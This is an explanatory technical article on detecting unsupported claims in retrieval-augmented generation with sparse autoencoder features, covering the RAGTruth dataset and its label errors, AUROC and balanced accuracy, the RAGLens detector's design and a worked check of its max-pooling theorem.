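# Using sparse autoencoder features to detect hallucinations in retrieval-augmented generation

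## Retrieval-augmented answers, unsupported claims and sparse autoencoders

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions using a language model and a collection of documents. The system searches the documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. This reduces invented facts but does not eliminate them. An answer can still contradict the passages or add claims that do not appear in them. Researchers call this hallucination and have built many kinds of detectors for it. One recent kind uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to break the numbers inside a language model, as it processes an answer, into thousands of separate features. A small classifier then uses some of those features to flag answers that the passages do not support.

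*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name RAG for a system that joins a retriever to a generator, the model that writes the answer. Its retriever searched 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. The approach appealed partly because people could inspect and replace the documents, which they can't easily do with facts stored in a model's weights. When human evaluators compared pairs of machine-written quiz questions, they judged the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the version without retrieval more factual in 7.1%.

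Many errors remain, though. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 answers from six 2023 models, including GPT-4, and annotators found unsupported material in 43% of the answers. Some of the answers were news summaries or descriptions of restaurants based on a data record. The detection literature uses "RAG" loosely, for any task in which the answer should rest on a supplied text, called the context.

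### Support and truth

Take a one-sentence passage: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 as the entrance to the World's Fair in Paris." A user asks when the tower opened and what it was for. A model might write any of these:

| Answer | Does the passage support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889, as the entrance to the World's Fair. | Yes | Yes |
| It opened in 1899, as the entrance to the World's Fair. | No: the passage has 1889 | No |
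| It opened in 1889, as the entrance to the World's Fair, and was the tallest structure in the world until 1930. | No: the passage has nothing on height | Yes |

The answer about height is correct, but it counts as unsupported because a reader could not confirm it from the passage alone. An answer can also be supported but false. If the passage misprinted the opening year as 1898, the answer "1898" would be an example. A detector of unsupported answers should not flag that answer, because the passage supports it.

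Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for machine-written summaries in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. In one example, a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's run for mayor of London did not give the year of the election, but a model's summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues considered such additions acceptable if they were true, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong.

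Researchers disagree on whether a true claim that is missing from the retrieved text should count as a hallucination. Lewis and colleagues counted such claims in RAG's favour. On one set of questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved document contained the answer. Niu and colleagues labelled such claims as hallucinations, for example the name of a local officer that the source text lacks, because models often get detailed facts wrong and the knowledge in their weights goes out of date. They separately tagged unsupported claims that may be true, so that users with looser requirements can exclude them. In what follows, an answer is unsupported if at least one of its claims contradicts the context or goes beyond it, whether or not the claim is true.

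Some contradictions are harder to spot than a wrong date. In one RAGTruth example, the passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy but gives 24 to 30 weeks as the time for the best pictures. The model's answer advised booking between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Every number in that answer appears in the passage, so a program that only matched words would miss the contradiction.

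### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation or hidden state. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model used repeatedly in this research, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

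What matters for detection is that an activation depends on all the text up to that token. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, the paper that introduced the detector RAGLens, write this as

h_t = Φ_L(y_1:t, q, C)

where q is the question, C is the context, y_1:t is the answer up to token t, and Φ_L is the model's computation up to layer L. When a model processes "1899" in the wrong answer above, its input already includes "1889" from the passage. Some trace of the clash could therefore sit in the activation. Nothing guarantees that it does, or that anyone could find it there.

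Reading the vector one coordinate at a time works badly because a single coordinate, or neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things, so a high value has no one meaning. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept a direction (a pattern across many coordinates) instead of its own coordinate. The directions overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few of the concepts are present at any one token. If this explanation is right, one should look for directions, without starting from a list of concepts.

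### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network that learns such directions from a large number of activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe it with an encoder and a decoder:

z = f(h)

h′ = b + Dz

The encoder f turns the activation h into a much longer list z, with one value per feature. The decoder rebuilds the activation as h′. It multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction, which is a column of the dictionary D, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector b. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average, over many activations, of

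‖h − h′‖² + λΩ(z)

Here ‖h − h′‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Ω(z) is the sparsity penalty, for instance the number of nonzero features, and λ sets its weight. Training uses no labels, so nobody specifies which concepts the SAE should find.

A toy case shows the trade-off. The activation is h = (1.3, 1.5), and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is the number of active features, with λ = 0.1 and b = 0.

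- With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) at values 1.3 and 1.5, the reconstruction is perfect. The loss is the price of two features, 0.2.
- With the direction (0.6, 0.8) alone at value 1.98, the reconstruction is about (1.19, 1.58). The error is about 0.02 and one feature costs 0.1, for a loss of about 0.12.
- With no features at all, nothing gets rebuilt, and the loss is 1.3² + 1.5² = 3.94.

The SAE uses the single feature, even though this makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. Real dictionaries are far larger. The public SAE that Xiong and colleagues used for Llama 2 7B has about 131,000 features, or 32 for every coordinate, and keeps 192 of them at each token.

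The encoder first computes a provisional value, called the pre-activation value, for every feature. In the toy case, suppose it takes the dot product of h with each direction, which gives 1.3, 1.5 and 1.98. A sparsity step then sets most of these values to zero. If it keeps only the largest, the output is (0, 0, 1.98).

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of features per token, those with the largest values, while a JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own threshold and zeroes any value below it. A zero can be misleading, especially with TopK. In the example, 1.5 was not small, but it was zeroed because 1.98 was larger, and a classifier that uses only the final values loses that information. Xiong and colleagues got better detection from pre-activation values than from the final sparse values on all three datasets where they compared the two, although training pushes the sparse values towards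 being readable.

Each SAE feature is meant to represent one recognisable concept, which a neuron usually doesn't, but this holds only partly in practice. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe splitting, where an SAE spreads one concept over several features, and absorption, where a narrow feature activates in place of a broader one in some cases that both should cover. For example, a feature for numbers might stay at zero on "1889" because a feature for years already covers it, so the zero wouldn't mean that the text has no number there. A feature's label ("years", "unsupported dates") is therefore a hypothesis about when the feature is active, and it needs testing on text that wasn't used to choose the label.

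### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores for answers more likely to be unsupported. Suppose it scores six answers that people have already labelled:

| Answer | Score | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | unsupported |
| B | 0.71 | supported |
| C | 0.45 | unsupported |
| D | 0.40 | supported |
| E | 0.22 | supported |
| F | 0.08 | supported |

AUROC is the chance that a random unsupported answer scores higher than a random supported one, so guessing gives 0.5 on average. The two unsupported answers (A and C) and four supported answers (B, D, E and F) make eight pairs. A outscores all four supported answers and C outscores all but B, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

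AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but a working detector also needs a cutoff for flagging them, and it can rank answers well yet do badly at the chosen cutoff. Balanced accuracy measures performance at a given cutoff, as the mean of the share of unsupported answers flagged and the share of supported answers passed. With a cutoff of 0.5, the detector flags A and B. It catches one of two unsupported answers and passes three of four supported ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.50 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. Raising the cutoff to 0.8 increases balanced accuracy to 0.75 but doesn't change the AUROC.

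Plain accuracy would be misleading here. At the cutoff of 0.5, the detector classifies four of six answers correctly, but so would a detector that flags nothing, which has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. The gap between that detector's accuracy and its balanced accuracy widens when unsupported answers are rare. In the corpus of Niu and colleagues, 401 of the 2,965 answers by GPT-3.5 had unsupported content, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 86% accurate on them.

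### From probes to features

In 2023, before SAEs were used to look for signs of falsehood in a model's internal states, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a dense probe, a classifier that works directly on activations, to tell true statements from false ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues tested whether individual SAE features carry a related signal. They prompted Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. Some features were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of entity, and the best were in the middle layers. For example, a "known"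 feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and an "unknown" feature on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The features also affected behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the smaller model's chat version, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they added the "known" direction, it made up facts about a player who does not exist.

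They also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones when the model answers. The best feature in one small Gemma chat model reached an AUROC of 0.732, measured before the answer begins, which is well above chance for a single feature but far from dependable. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases about undisclosed or undecided matters. It is a signal about the model's stored knowledge, whereas detecting hallucinations in RAG requires checking whether the answer agrees with the retrieved passage. A model can contradict the passage when answering about a player it knows well, such as Michael Jordan, and follow it exactly when answering about an obscure one. Detectors such as ReDeEP had already used internal signals to check answers against a context, but without SAEs. *SAFE* (Abdaljalil, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) had applied SAEs to hallucination in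 general and to rewriting queries. When Xiong and colleagues took up the question, it was still unclear whether SAE features respond to a mismatch between an answer and its context.

Any detector of this kind needs access to the activations of a model, called the reader model. The reader model must therefore be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, which rules out models that companies offer only through an API. The detector also needs an SAE trained on that same model, because features do not carry over from one model to another. Public SAEs exist for several Gemma and Llama models. Xiong and colleagues trained their own where they found none, as for Llama 2 13B and two small Qwen3 models.

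The reader model does not have to be the generator. One can give a Llama model the question, the context and GPT-4's answer, and record its activations as it processes them. Any signal then comes from how the Llama model processes the finished text, so it cannot show what happened inside GPT-4 when it wrote the answer.

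## Collecting answers labelled as supported or unsupported

Each example used to train a detector contains a question or instruction, the context, an answer, and an annotator's label for whether the context supports the answer. The reader model processes the text, and the classifier learns which features differ between supported and unsupported answers. The classifier has no other information about what "unsupported" means. If the annotators accept true statements that are missing from the context, the detector learns to accept them too. It may also learn to flag answers about restaurants if most of the unsupported answers in the training data are about restaurants.

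The errors can be natural, or researchers can induce them by telling a model to hallucinate. Inducing errors takes less work because the labels are known in advance, but induced errors are much easier to detect. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured the difference using F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught. A fine-tuned classifier reached an F1 of 99.6% on induced errors but only 66–69% on two sets of natural errors, one of which was RAGTruth, the main dataset in this area of research.

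### RAGTruth

Niu and colleagues started from 2,965 source texts, which belong to three tasks:

- **Question answering:** 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, each with three retrieved passages.
- **Text from structured data:** 1,033 Yelp records of restaurants and nightlife venues, in a format of named fields and values called JSON, with up to three customer reviews. The model writes a description of the business.
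- **Summarisation:** 943 news articles.

Six models each wrote one answer per source, for a total of 17,790. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar fields then marked the exact words that the source did not support. They classed each marked span as a conflict with the source or as baseless information, and as evident or subtle. For example, writing that a restaurant "takes reservations" when that field in its record is "false" is an evident conflict. Changing a recipe's "onions" to "cooked onions" is a subtle baseless addition. Two people labelled every answer independently, agreeing on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans. Answers on which they differed considerably received a third review.

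The share of answers with at least one marked span varies enormously:

| Generator | Question answering | Structured data | Summarisation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% | 66% |
| All six | 29% | 69% | 30% | 43% |

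These differences let a classifier score well without comparing any answer with its context. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested a rule that flags every answer written from structured data and passes all the others. The rule reached an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama 2 7B. The paper also found that a simple classifier could use that model's activations to identify perfectly which prompts contained JSON, so a detector could easily learn this rule by accident.

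A detector would do about as well by recognising which model wrote the answer. Based on Niu and colleagues' counts, a rule that flags every answer from the four open-weight models and passes every answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have an AUROC of 0.70. Xiong and colleagues prevent this in their main comparison by giving each detector answers from only one Llama 2 model. Recognising the task could still raise a detector's score unless researchers report results for each task separately, as Niu and colleagues did.

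### Dolly, AggreFact and TofuEval

Dolly (Accurate Context) contains summarisation, information extraction and question-answering tasks, each with a document checked for relevance and accuracy. The original labels did not include answers from every generator, so three annotators with graduate-level qualifications labelled the rest for *ReDeEP* (2024).

The Dolly dataset is small. Chen and colleagues report that its sister set, which uses noisier passages, has 100 prompts and seven generators. Xiong and colleagues list many Dolly accuracies that are whole hundredths (0.62, 0.67, 0.68), which would fit about 100 answers per generator. They train on one half and test on the other, then swap the halves, so each of their Dolly detectors probably learns from only about 50 answers.

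AggreFact gathers machine-written summaries and human judgements from earlier studies of factual consistency. Xiong and colleagues use the summaries by T5, BART and PEGASUS, which are older and smaller models than those in RAGTruth. TofuEval contains summaries that language models wrote about one topic in a longer dialogue. Xiong and colleagues use its meeting transcripts, for which annotators judged each summary sentence and explained any errors. They train on AggreFact's validation set and TofuEval's development set and test on the official test sets, but do not report the sizes. Each dataset covers only one kind of task, so a detector cannot use the task as a shortcut within either dataset.

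### Whole answers or spans

Xiong and colleagues train on one label per answer. RAGTruth is usually converted to this format by counting an answer as unsupported if it has at least one marked span of any type. An answer with one wrong word then gets the same label as one that is entirely invented. Unsupported answers in RAGTruth have 1.9 marked spans on average, and the classifier has to learn which part of the answer is unsupported from the label alone.

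Span labels mark which words are unsupported, but they cost more to produce than labels for whole answers and are less reliable, as the lower agreement between annotators shows. Labelling each sentence is a compromise, but it doesn't separate the supported words in a sentence from the unsupported ones. *CORTEX* (2026) uses HalluRAG, a dataset with one label per sentence, and treats every token of a flagged sentence as hallucinated. If only the date is unsupported in "It opened in 1899, as the entrance to the World's Fair", this would train a detector to treat the World's Fair as unsupported too.

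The conversion also merges kinds of error that a detector may not handle equally well. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares 45 uncertainty scores on 1,959 RAGTruth answers per model. Even with the answers and scores fixed, a score's AUROC changes depending on whether an error means any marked span, only conflicts, or only baseless information.

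### True additions and empty fields

RAGTruth counts information that is not in the retrieved text as unsupported, even if it is true. It separately tags claims that may be true, which make up 13% of all marked spans and 29% of those in question answering. If these spans were not counted, an answer with no other marked span would be labelled as supported.

The labelling of null values affects GPT-4's error count even more. A null field in a Yelp record means that the value is unknown, but models often treat it as "no". For example, if the field for outdoor seating is null, the description may state that there is no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues count this as baseless information. Such cases make up 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's descriptions, so more than half of its errors on this task would disappear if they were not counted.

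Other datasets use different criteria for deciding what counts as supported. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to label each sentence "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" or "Supplementary", and counted "Supplementary" sentences as faithful. Merging datasets without checking for such differences may result in training the classifier on similar answers with opposite labels.

### Human or model-made labels

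Human labelling is slow and expensive, and it covers only the generators whose answers people have judged. A language model can label new answers cheaply. *LEMON* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B as a judge to extend RAGTruth to three more generators. In a sample of its labels, the judge mainly erred by flagging too much, mostly in question answering and text generated from structured data, and clear misses were rare.

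Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared a judge of the same size and family with the spans that human annotators marked in RAGTruth. They split answers into single claims and could match 6,921 of them to positions in the text. The judge flagged 86% of the claims that overlapped a human-marked span, but only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped one. Many of the other 1,549 flagged claims are presumably false alarms, though some may be errors that the annotators missed.

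Model judges also disagree with each other about how common errors are. When three of them assessed the same 916 automatically rewritten answers, one found unsupported content in 65% and another in 98%. Xiong and colleagues tested judges on 450 answers by Llama 2 7B, apparently those in RAGTruth's test set. GPT-4o flagged 38%, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 44% and OpenAI's o3 flagged 64%. RAGTruth's annotators had found unsupported content in 52% of the test answers, and two new human annotators found it in 71% of a sample of 45. Human labels therefore vary too, although 45 answers is a small sample.

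Another common method is to have a model label the answers and people check the labels. *LUMINA* (2025) reports that GPT-4o produced HalluRAG's labels and humans verified them.

### Splitting by source document

Each RAGTruth source has six answers. If 15% of the answers were chosen at random for testing, nearly every test answer would share its source with at least one training answer. A detector could then learn that a particular source tends to cause errors, for instance because its record is full of null fields, and score well on the test set by recognising that source. Assigning whole sources to either the training or the test set prevents this, because all six answers stay together.

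Niu and colleagues did this. They drew 150 sources at random from each task for the test set, which gives the following counts:

| Task | Sources | Training answers per generator | Test answers per generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 989 | 839 | 150 |
| Structured data | 1,033 | 883 | 150 |
| Summarisation | 943 | 793 | 150 |
| All | 2,965 | 2,515 | 450 |

This makes 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers across all six generators. Some studies use slightly fewer. For example, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) uses 822 training answers and 149 test answers for Llama 2 7B in question answering.

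A detector for one generator's answers therefore has about 2,500 training examples and 450 test examples. A measured accuracy of 75% on that test set has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences between detectors are weak evidence that one is better. On a single task, with 150 test answers, the margin is about seven points.

Unsupported answers are less common in RAGTruth's test set than in its training set. Mulakkayala and colleagues count 943 in the test set, or 35% of its answers. Subtracting these from the total number of unsupported answers leaves 6,721 in the training set, or 45%. Both sets have the same generators and nearly the same mix of tasks, and a random draw of 450 sources should rarely produce such a gap. Perhaps the annotators were less inclined to mark text as unsupported in the test set.

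### Errors in RAGTruth's labels

Two later projects rechecked the test set and found far more errors in the answers. The first relabelled 408 answers from question answering and summarisation and published them as RAGTruth++. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of marked spans in these answers rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then relabelled nearly the whole test set, 2,675 answers. They first used a language model to check every answer, and its results differed from the original labels for 1,546. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and settled their differences by discussion. They found at least one unsupported span in 676 answers that originally had none. Adding these to the 943 answers already labelled unsupported would raise the unsupported share of the test set from 35% to about 60%.

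They sorted the 3,540 new spans by type:

| Type of error | New spans |
|---|---|
| Generalisation that the source does not support | 1,367 |
| Wrong number or faulty logic | 900 |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 |
| Outside knowledge overriding the source | 286 |
| Other | 366 |

Many of the errors in unsupported answers are small. One source reports that 100 people fell ill on a ship, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another answer changes the plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe".

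The new labels also call for some caution. People reviewed only the answers that the model had picked out, plus 70 others, whose labels were over 98% accurate. The reviewers were also developing a detector, which they later tested on these labels. The paper gives 1,546 as both the number of answers that the model picked out and the number whose labels differ from the original ones. Taken literally, this means that the reviewers never sided with the original annotators, so some of the 676 may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. Still, mistakes like the one about the passengers are plain errors under RAGTruth's own rules, and RAGTruth++ also suggests that the original labels contain mistakes.

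### How missed errors distort training and scores

If the new labels are right and no label changed from unsupported to supported, 676 of the 1,757 test answers originally labelled supported contain an error. A perfect detector would flag all 676, and each would count as a false alarm under the original labels. Measured against those labels, the detector would catch 100% of the unsupported answers but pass only 62% of the supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.81. Its AUROC would also be about 0.81 if it gave the same scores to errors missed in the original labelling as to errors marked in it.

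A detector that flags exactly what the original annotators flagged would have a measured balanced accuracy of 1.00, but it would catch only 58% of the answers that really contain errors. Its true balanced accuracy would be 0.79, slightly below the measured score of the perfect detector.

Errors that the annotators missed can therefore lower a detector's score if it flags them, or raise it if it misses them too. Under these assumptions, a detector can exceed 0.81 only if it scores the missed errors lower than the marked ones. Training on labels made in the same way encourages this. Xiong and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.81 on RAGTruth for both of their Llama 2 models, although the limit for those two generators alone may be different.

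The effect on training depends on which errors the annotators missed. If they missed 42% of unsupported answers at random, a feature that is active on every unsupported answer and on no others would still separate the two groups perfectly. The classifier would give such answers a 58% chance of being unsupported, and a lower cutoff would correct for that. But if annotators regularly overlook one kind of error, such as a slightly altered total, the classifier learns to treat answers with that error as supported, and changing the cutoff doesn't fix this. Chen and colleagues found that label errors that depend on the content of the answer hurt detectors significantly, unlike random ones. The types of error that Yu and colleagues list suggest that RAGTruth's missed errors are at least partly of this kind. Both re-annotation projects cover only test answers, so a detector trained on RAGTruth's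 15,090 training answers still learns from the original labels.

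## Building the detector, from answer to score

Xiong and colleagues build RAGLens in six steps. They choose a reader model and an SAE, run each labelled answer through both, reduce the SAE's output to one value per feature, rank the features by how informative they are about the label, fit a classifier on the top 1,000, and flag answers whose score passes a cutoff. The reader model and the SAE stay fixed. The labels affect only the ranking, the classifier and possibly the cutoff, so adapting the detector to new labels doesn't require retraining either network.

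### Choosing the reader model, layer and SAE

An SAE works only at the point in a model whose activations it learned to rebuild, so the public SAEs limit the choice of reader model and layer. Here are two of the configurations that Xiong and colleagues used:

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 16 |
| What the SAE encodes | Output of layer 15 | Output of the feed-forward block in layer 6 |
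| Features in the dictionary | About 131,000 | About 131,000 |
| Features kept per token (TopK) | 192 | 32 |
| Source of the SAE | Hugging Face user yuzhaouoe | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group |

Layers are numbered from zero, so layer 15 of Llama 2 7B is the sixteenth of 32. In each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The SAE for the smaller model encodes only what this block adds to the activation.

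Anyone rebuilding the smaller detector should check the size of its SAE's dictionary. Xiong and colleagues give 32 features per coordinate, which would make 65,536 features for a model with 2,048 coordinates. But the SAE has "131k" in its name, and they discuss feature number 121,247, so the true ratio must be 64.

To see which layers work best, Xiong and colleagues trained detectors across the full depth of four models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3 0.6B and 4B. On RAGTruth's summaries and question answering, detection peaked around the middle layers in all four. On descriptions written from structured data, the layer made little difference. Perhaps many errors in those descriptions come with a signal, such as a mention of outdoor seating, that is about equally detectable at any depth, but they did not test an explanation.

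They report no such comparison of layers for the two Llama 2 models behind their main results. They used layer 15 for both, which is halfway through the 7B model but 40% of the way through the 40-layer 13B model. For a new reader model, the middle layer is a sensible place to start. Comparing layers on part of the training data is safer than using the test set, because the best of 30 noisy test results will look better than it is.

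Because features do not carry over between models, changing the reader model later means ranking the features and fitting the classifier again.

### Running the answer through the model

The reader model processes the question or instruction, then the context, then the finished answer in one pass, without generating anything. The SAE's encoder then turns the layer's activation at each answer token t into feature values z_t, where t runs from 1 to T, the number of tokens in the answer. The detector doesn't use the activations on the question or the context, so the context affects it only through attention, which carries information from the passages into the activations on the answer.

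Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens. If the end of a long document is cut to fit this limit, a claim based on the missing part will have no support in the text the model processed. The prompt format should be the same when training the detector and when using it, because the activations depend on everything that comes before the answer.

For a 200-token answer, the autoencoder outputs 200 × 131,072 values, or about 26 million. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these take up 105 megabytes, and 2,515 such answers, the size of RAGTruth's training set for one generator, would take up 264 gigabytes. Keeping only one value per feature for each answer reduces this to 1.3 gigabytes.

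### Pre-activation values or final values

A rebuilder also has to decide whether to keep the pre-activation values or the final sparse ones. Xiong and colleagues compared the two with Llama 3.2 1B. They also tried a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. The table gives balanced accuracy:

| Dataset | SAE, pre-activation | SAE, final | Transcoder, pre-activation | Transcoder, final |
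|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.778 | 0.759 |
| AggreFact | 0.731 | 0.694 | 0.747 | 0.737 |
| TofuEval | 0.687 | 0.564 | 0.665 | 0.620 |

Pre-activation values did better than final values in all six comparisons. The gap was largest on TofuEval, where the final SAE values did not do much better than guessing. The choice between SAE and transcoder mattered less.

This SAE keeps only 32 features per token, so its sparsity step discards an unusually large amount. The gap may be smaller for Llama 2 7B, whose SAE keeps 192. It should be smaller still for the SAE that Xiong and colleagues used with Llama 3.1 8B, because its ReLU activation only sets negative values to zero. A feature's largest value over an answer is therefore the same before and after the sparsity step, unless the feature is negative on every token.

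Xiong and colleagues do not state whether their main results use pre-activation or final values, and the evidence is mixed. They define the detector's inputs as sparse features, with only a few active at each token, and their theorem about max pooling assumes values that are mostly zero. Both details fit the final values. But on the project page, *RAGLens* (2026), they write that the comparison of extractors supports the design in their "final RAGLens pipeline", which suggests pre-activation values. Their conference slides list the finding from that comparison but do not specify which values the main results use.

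The paper's remark that the finished detector has to encode only a small subset of the features also suggests that it uses pre-activation values. Each pre-activation value depends only on the activation and that feature's own encoder weights, so computing a thousand of them takes about 4 million multiplications per token in Llama 2 7B, compared with 537 million for the whole dictionary. Final TopK values require computing every feature to find out which are in the top 192. Someone rebuilding the detector should probably use pre-activation values, which performed better and need less computation, but anyone trying to reproduce the published numbers would first need to check which values the released code uses.

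### Max pooling

The labels apply to whole answers, so the detector needs one value per feature per answer. RAGLens keeps the largest:

z̄_k = max over t of z_t,k

Suppose a feature responds to unsupported dates, and the answer is "It opened in 1899, as the entrance to the World's Fair." The feature's values might be −0.4 on "It", 0.2 on "opened", 0.9 on "in", 2.1 on "1899" and below 0.5 on every later token. Max pooling keeps only the 2.1, so the classifier does not receive that value's position or the number of other tokens with high values.

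The obvious alternative is to use only the last token. This isn't a hopeless summary, since the activation there depends on the whole answer, but it can lose whatever the model registered at "1899" and did not carry forward. Xiong and colleagues tested both options with Llama 2 7B, along with two changes to the later steps. The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth's three tasks:

| Values | Features | Classifier | Summaries | Question answering | Structured data |
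|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Selected | GAM | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Max-pooled | All | Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| Max-pooled | Selected | Logistic regression | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.801 |
| Max-pooled | Selected | GAM | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.845 |

With the same selection method and classifier, max pooling has a higher AUROC than the last token, by about 0.07 on summaries and question answering but only 0.015 on descriptions from structured data. If each test set has one generator's 150 answers, an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.07. Comparing two detectors on the same answers narrows this somewhat, so the gains on summaries and question answering are probably real, but the gain on structured data could easily be noise.

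The comparison omits mean pooling, which averages each feature over the answer. A toy calculation suggests that the better pooling method depends on how the evidence is spread across the answer. In this calculation, the answer has 200 tokens, and a feature's pre-activation values are random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

- If one wrong date adds 5 to the value at a single token, the mean rises by 5/200, or 0.025. The mean itself varies by about 0.07 from answer to answer, so the rise disappears in the noise. The largest of 200 noise values is usually around 2.7, so a value near 5 stands out.
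- If the whole answer drifts from its source and every token's value rises by 0.2, the mean rises by nearly three times its usual variation. The maximum also rises by 0.2, but this is only half of its usual variation.

Max pooling suits errors confined to a word or two, and unsupported answers in RAGTruth have about two marked spans on average. Mean pooling might work better for long invented passages. Testing this would take one more run per dataset.

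### What Theorem 1 proves

Xiong and colleagues justify max pooling with a theorem about mutual information, which measures how many bits of information a feature's value provides about the label. If half of the answers are unsupported, the label contains 1 bit of information, so a feature that predicted the label perfectly would score 1 and an uninformative feature would score 0.

For the theorem, they assume that a feature is zero at most tokens. At each token it becomes active with probability p₁ if the answer is unsupported and p₀ if the answer is supported, independently of all other tokens. When it is active, the size of its value does not depend on the label. Let π be the share of unsupported answers, p̄ the plain average of p₁ and p₀, and Δp the difference p₁ − p₀. If Tp̄ is much smaller than 1, so that the feature is usually inactive throughout the answer, then

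I(z̄; ℓ) = π(1 − π) / (2 ln 2) × T(Δp)² / p̄ + O((Tp̄)²)

where ℓ is the label and the last term is a remainder that should be small. The pooled value is informative whenever the two rates differ. The information grows in proportion to the length of the answer and to the square of the difference between the rates.

Suppose T = 200, the classes are equal in size, and the feature is active at 0.15% of tokens in unsupported answers and 0.05% in supported ones. Then p̄ = 0.001, Δp = 0.001 and T(Δp)²/p̄ = 0.2. The factor in front is 0.25 / 1.386, or 0.180, and the formula gives 0.036 bits.

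The proof starts from a simpler question: is the feature active anywhere in the answer? The probability of that is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^T

which is 0.259 for unsupported answers, 0.095 for supported ones and 0.177 overall. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability q is h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The information is the uncertainty without the label minus the average uncertainty with it:

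h(0.177) − [h(0.259) + h(0.095)] / 2 = 0.674 − (0.826 + 0.454) / 2 = 0.034 bits

This is close to the formula's 0.036. The size of the maximum adds almost nothing here because it depends on the label only when the feature is active at more than one token, which is rare.

The rates in this example are realistic for final values. The SAE for Llama 2 7B keeps 192 of about 131,000 features at each token, so the average feature is active at 0.15% of tokens. But the features chosen for a detector may well be active more often, and then the condition that Tp̄ is small fails.

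The assumption that activations are independent across tokens is also doubtful. A feature for dates is likely to be active on several neighbouring tokens of the same date, so 200 tokens give it far fewer than 200 independent chances to activate. The formula also uses the same length T for both classes, although a feature has more chances to activate in a longer answer, whether or not that answer contains errors.

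The formula is also accurate only if p₁ and p₀ are fairly close, which the theorem does not require. Take a feature that is never active in supported answers and is active at 0.01% of tokens in unsupported ones, again with 200 tokens and equal classes. The exact information is 0.0100 bits, but the formula gives 0.0072. The difference of 0.0028 is far larger than (Tp̄)², which is 0.0001, and the formula stays about 28% too low even as the feature becomes rarer. The proof expands h as a series and treats the third-order term as negligible, but the coefficient of that term grows as activations become rarer. The broader conclusion that max pooling preserves information about rare features still holds, but the formula understates that information for features that activate only in unsupported answers, which matter most for detection.

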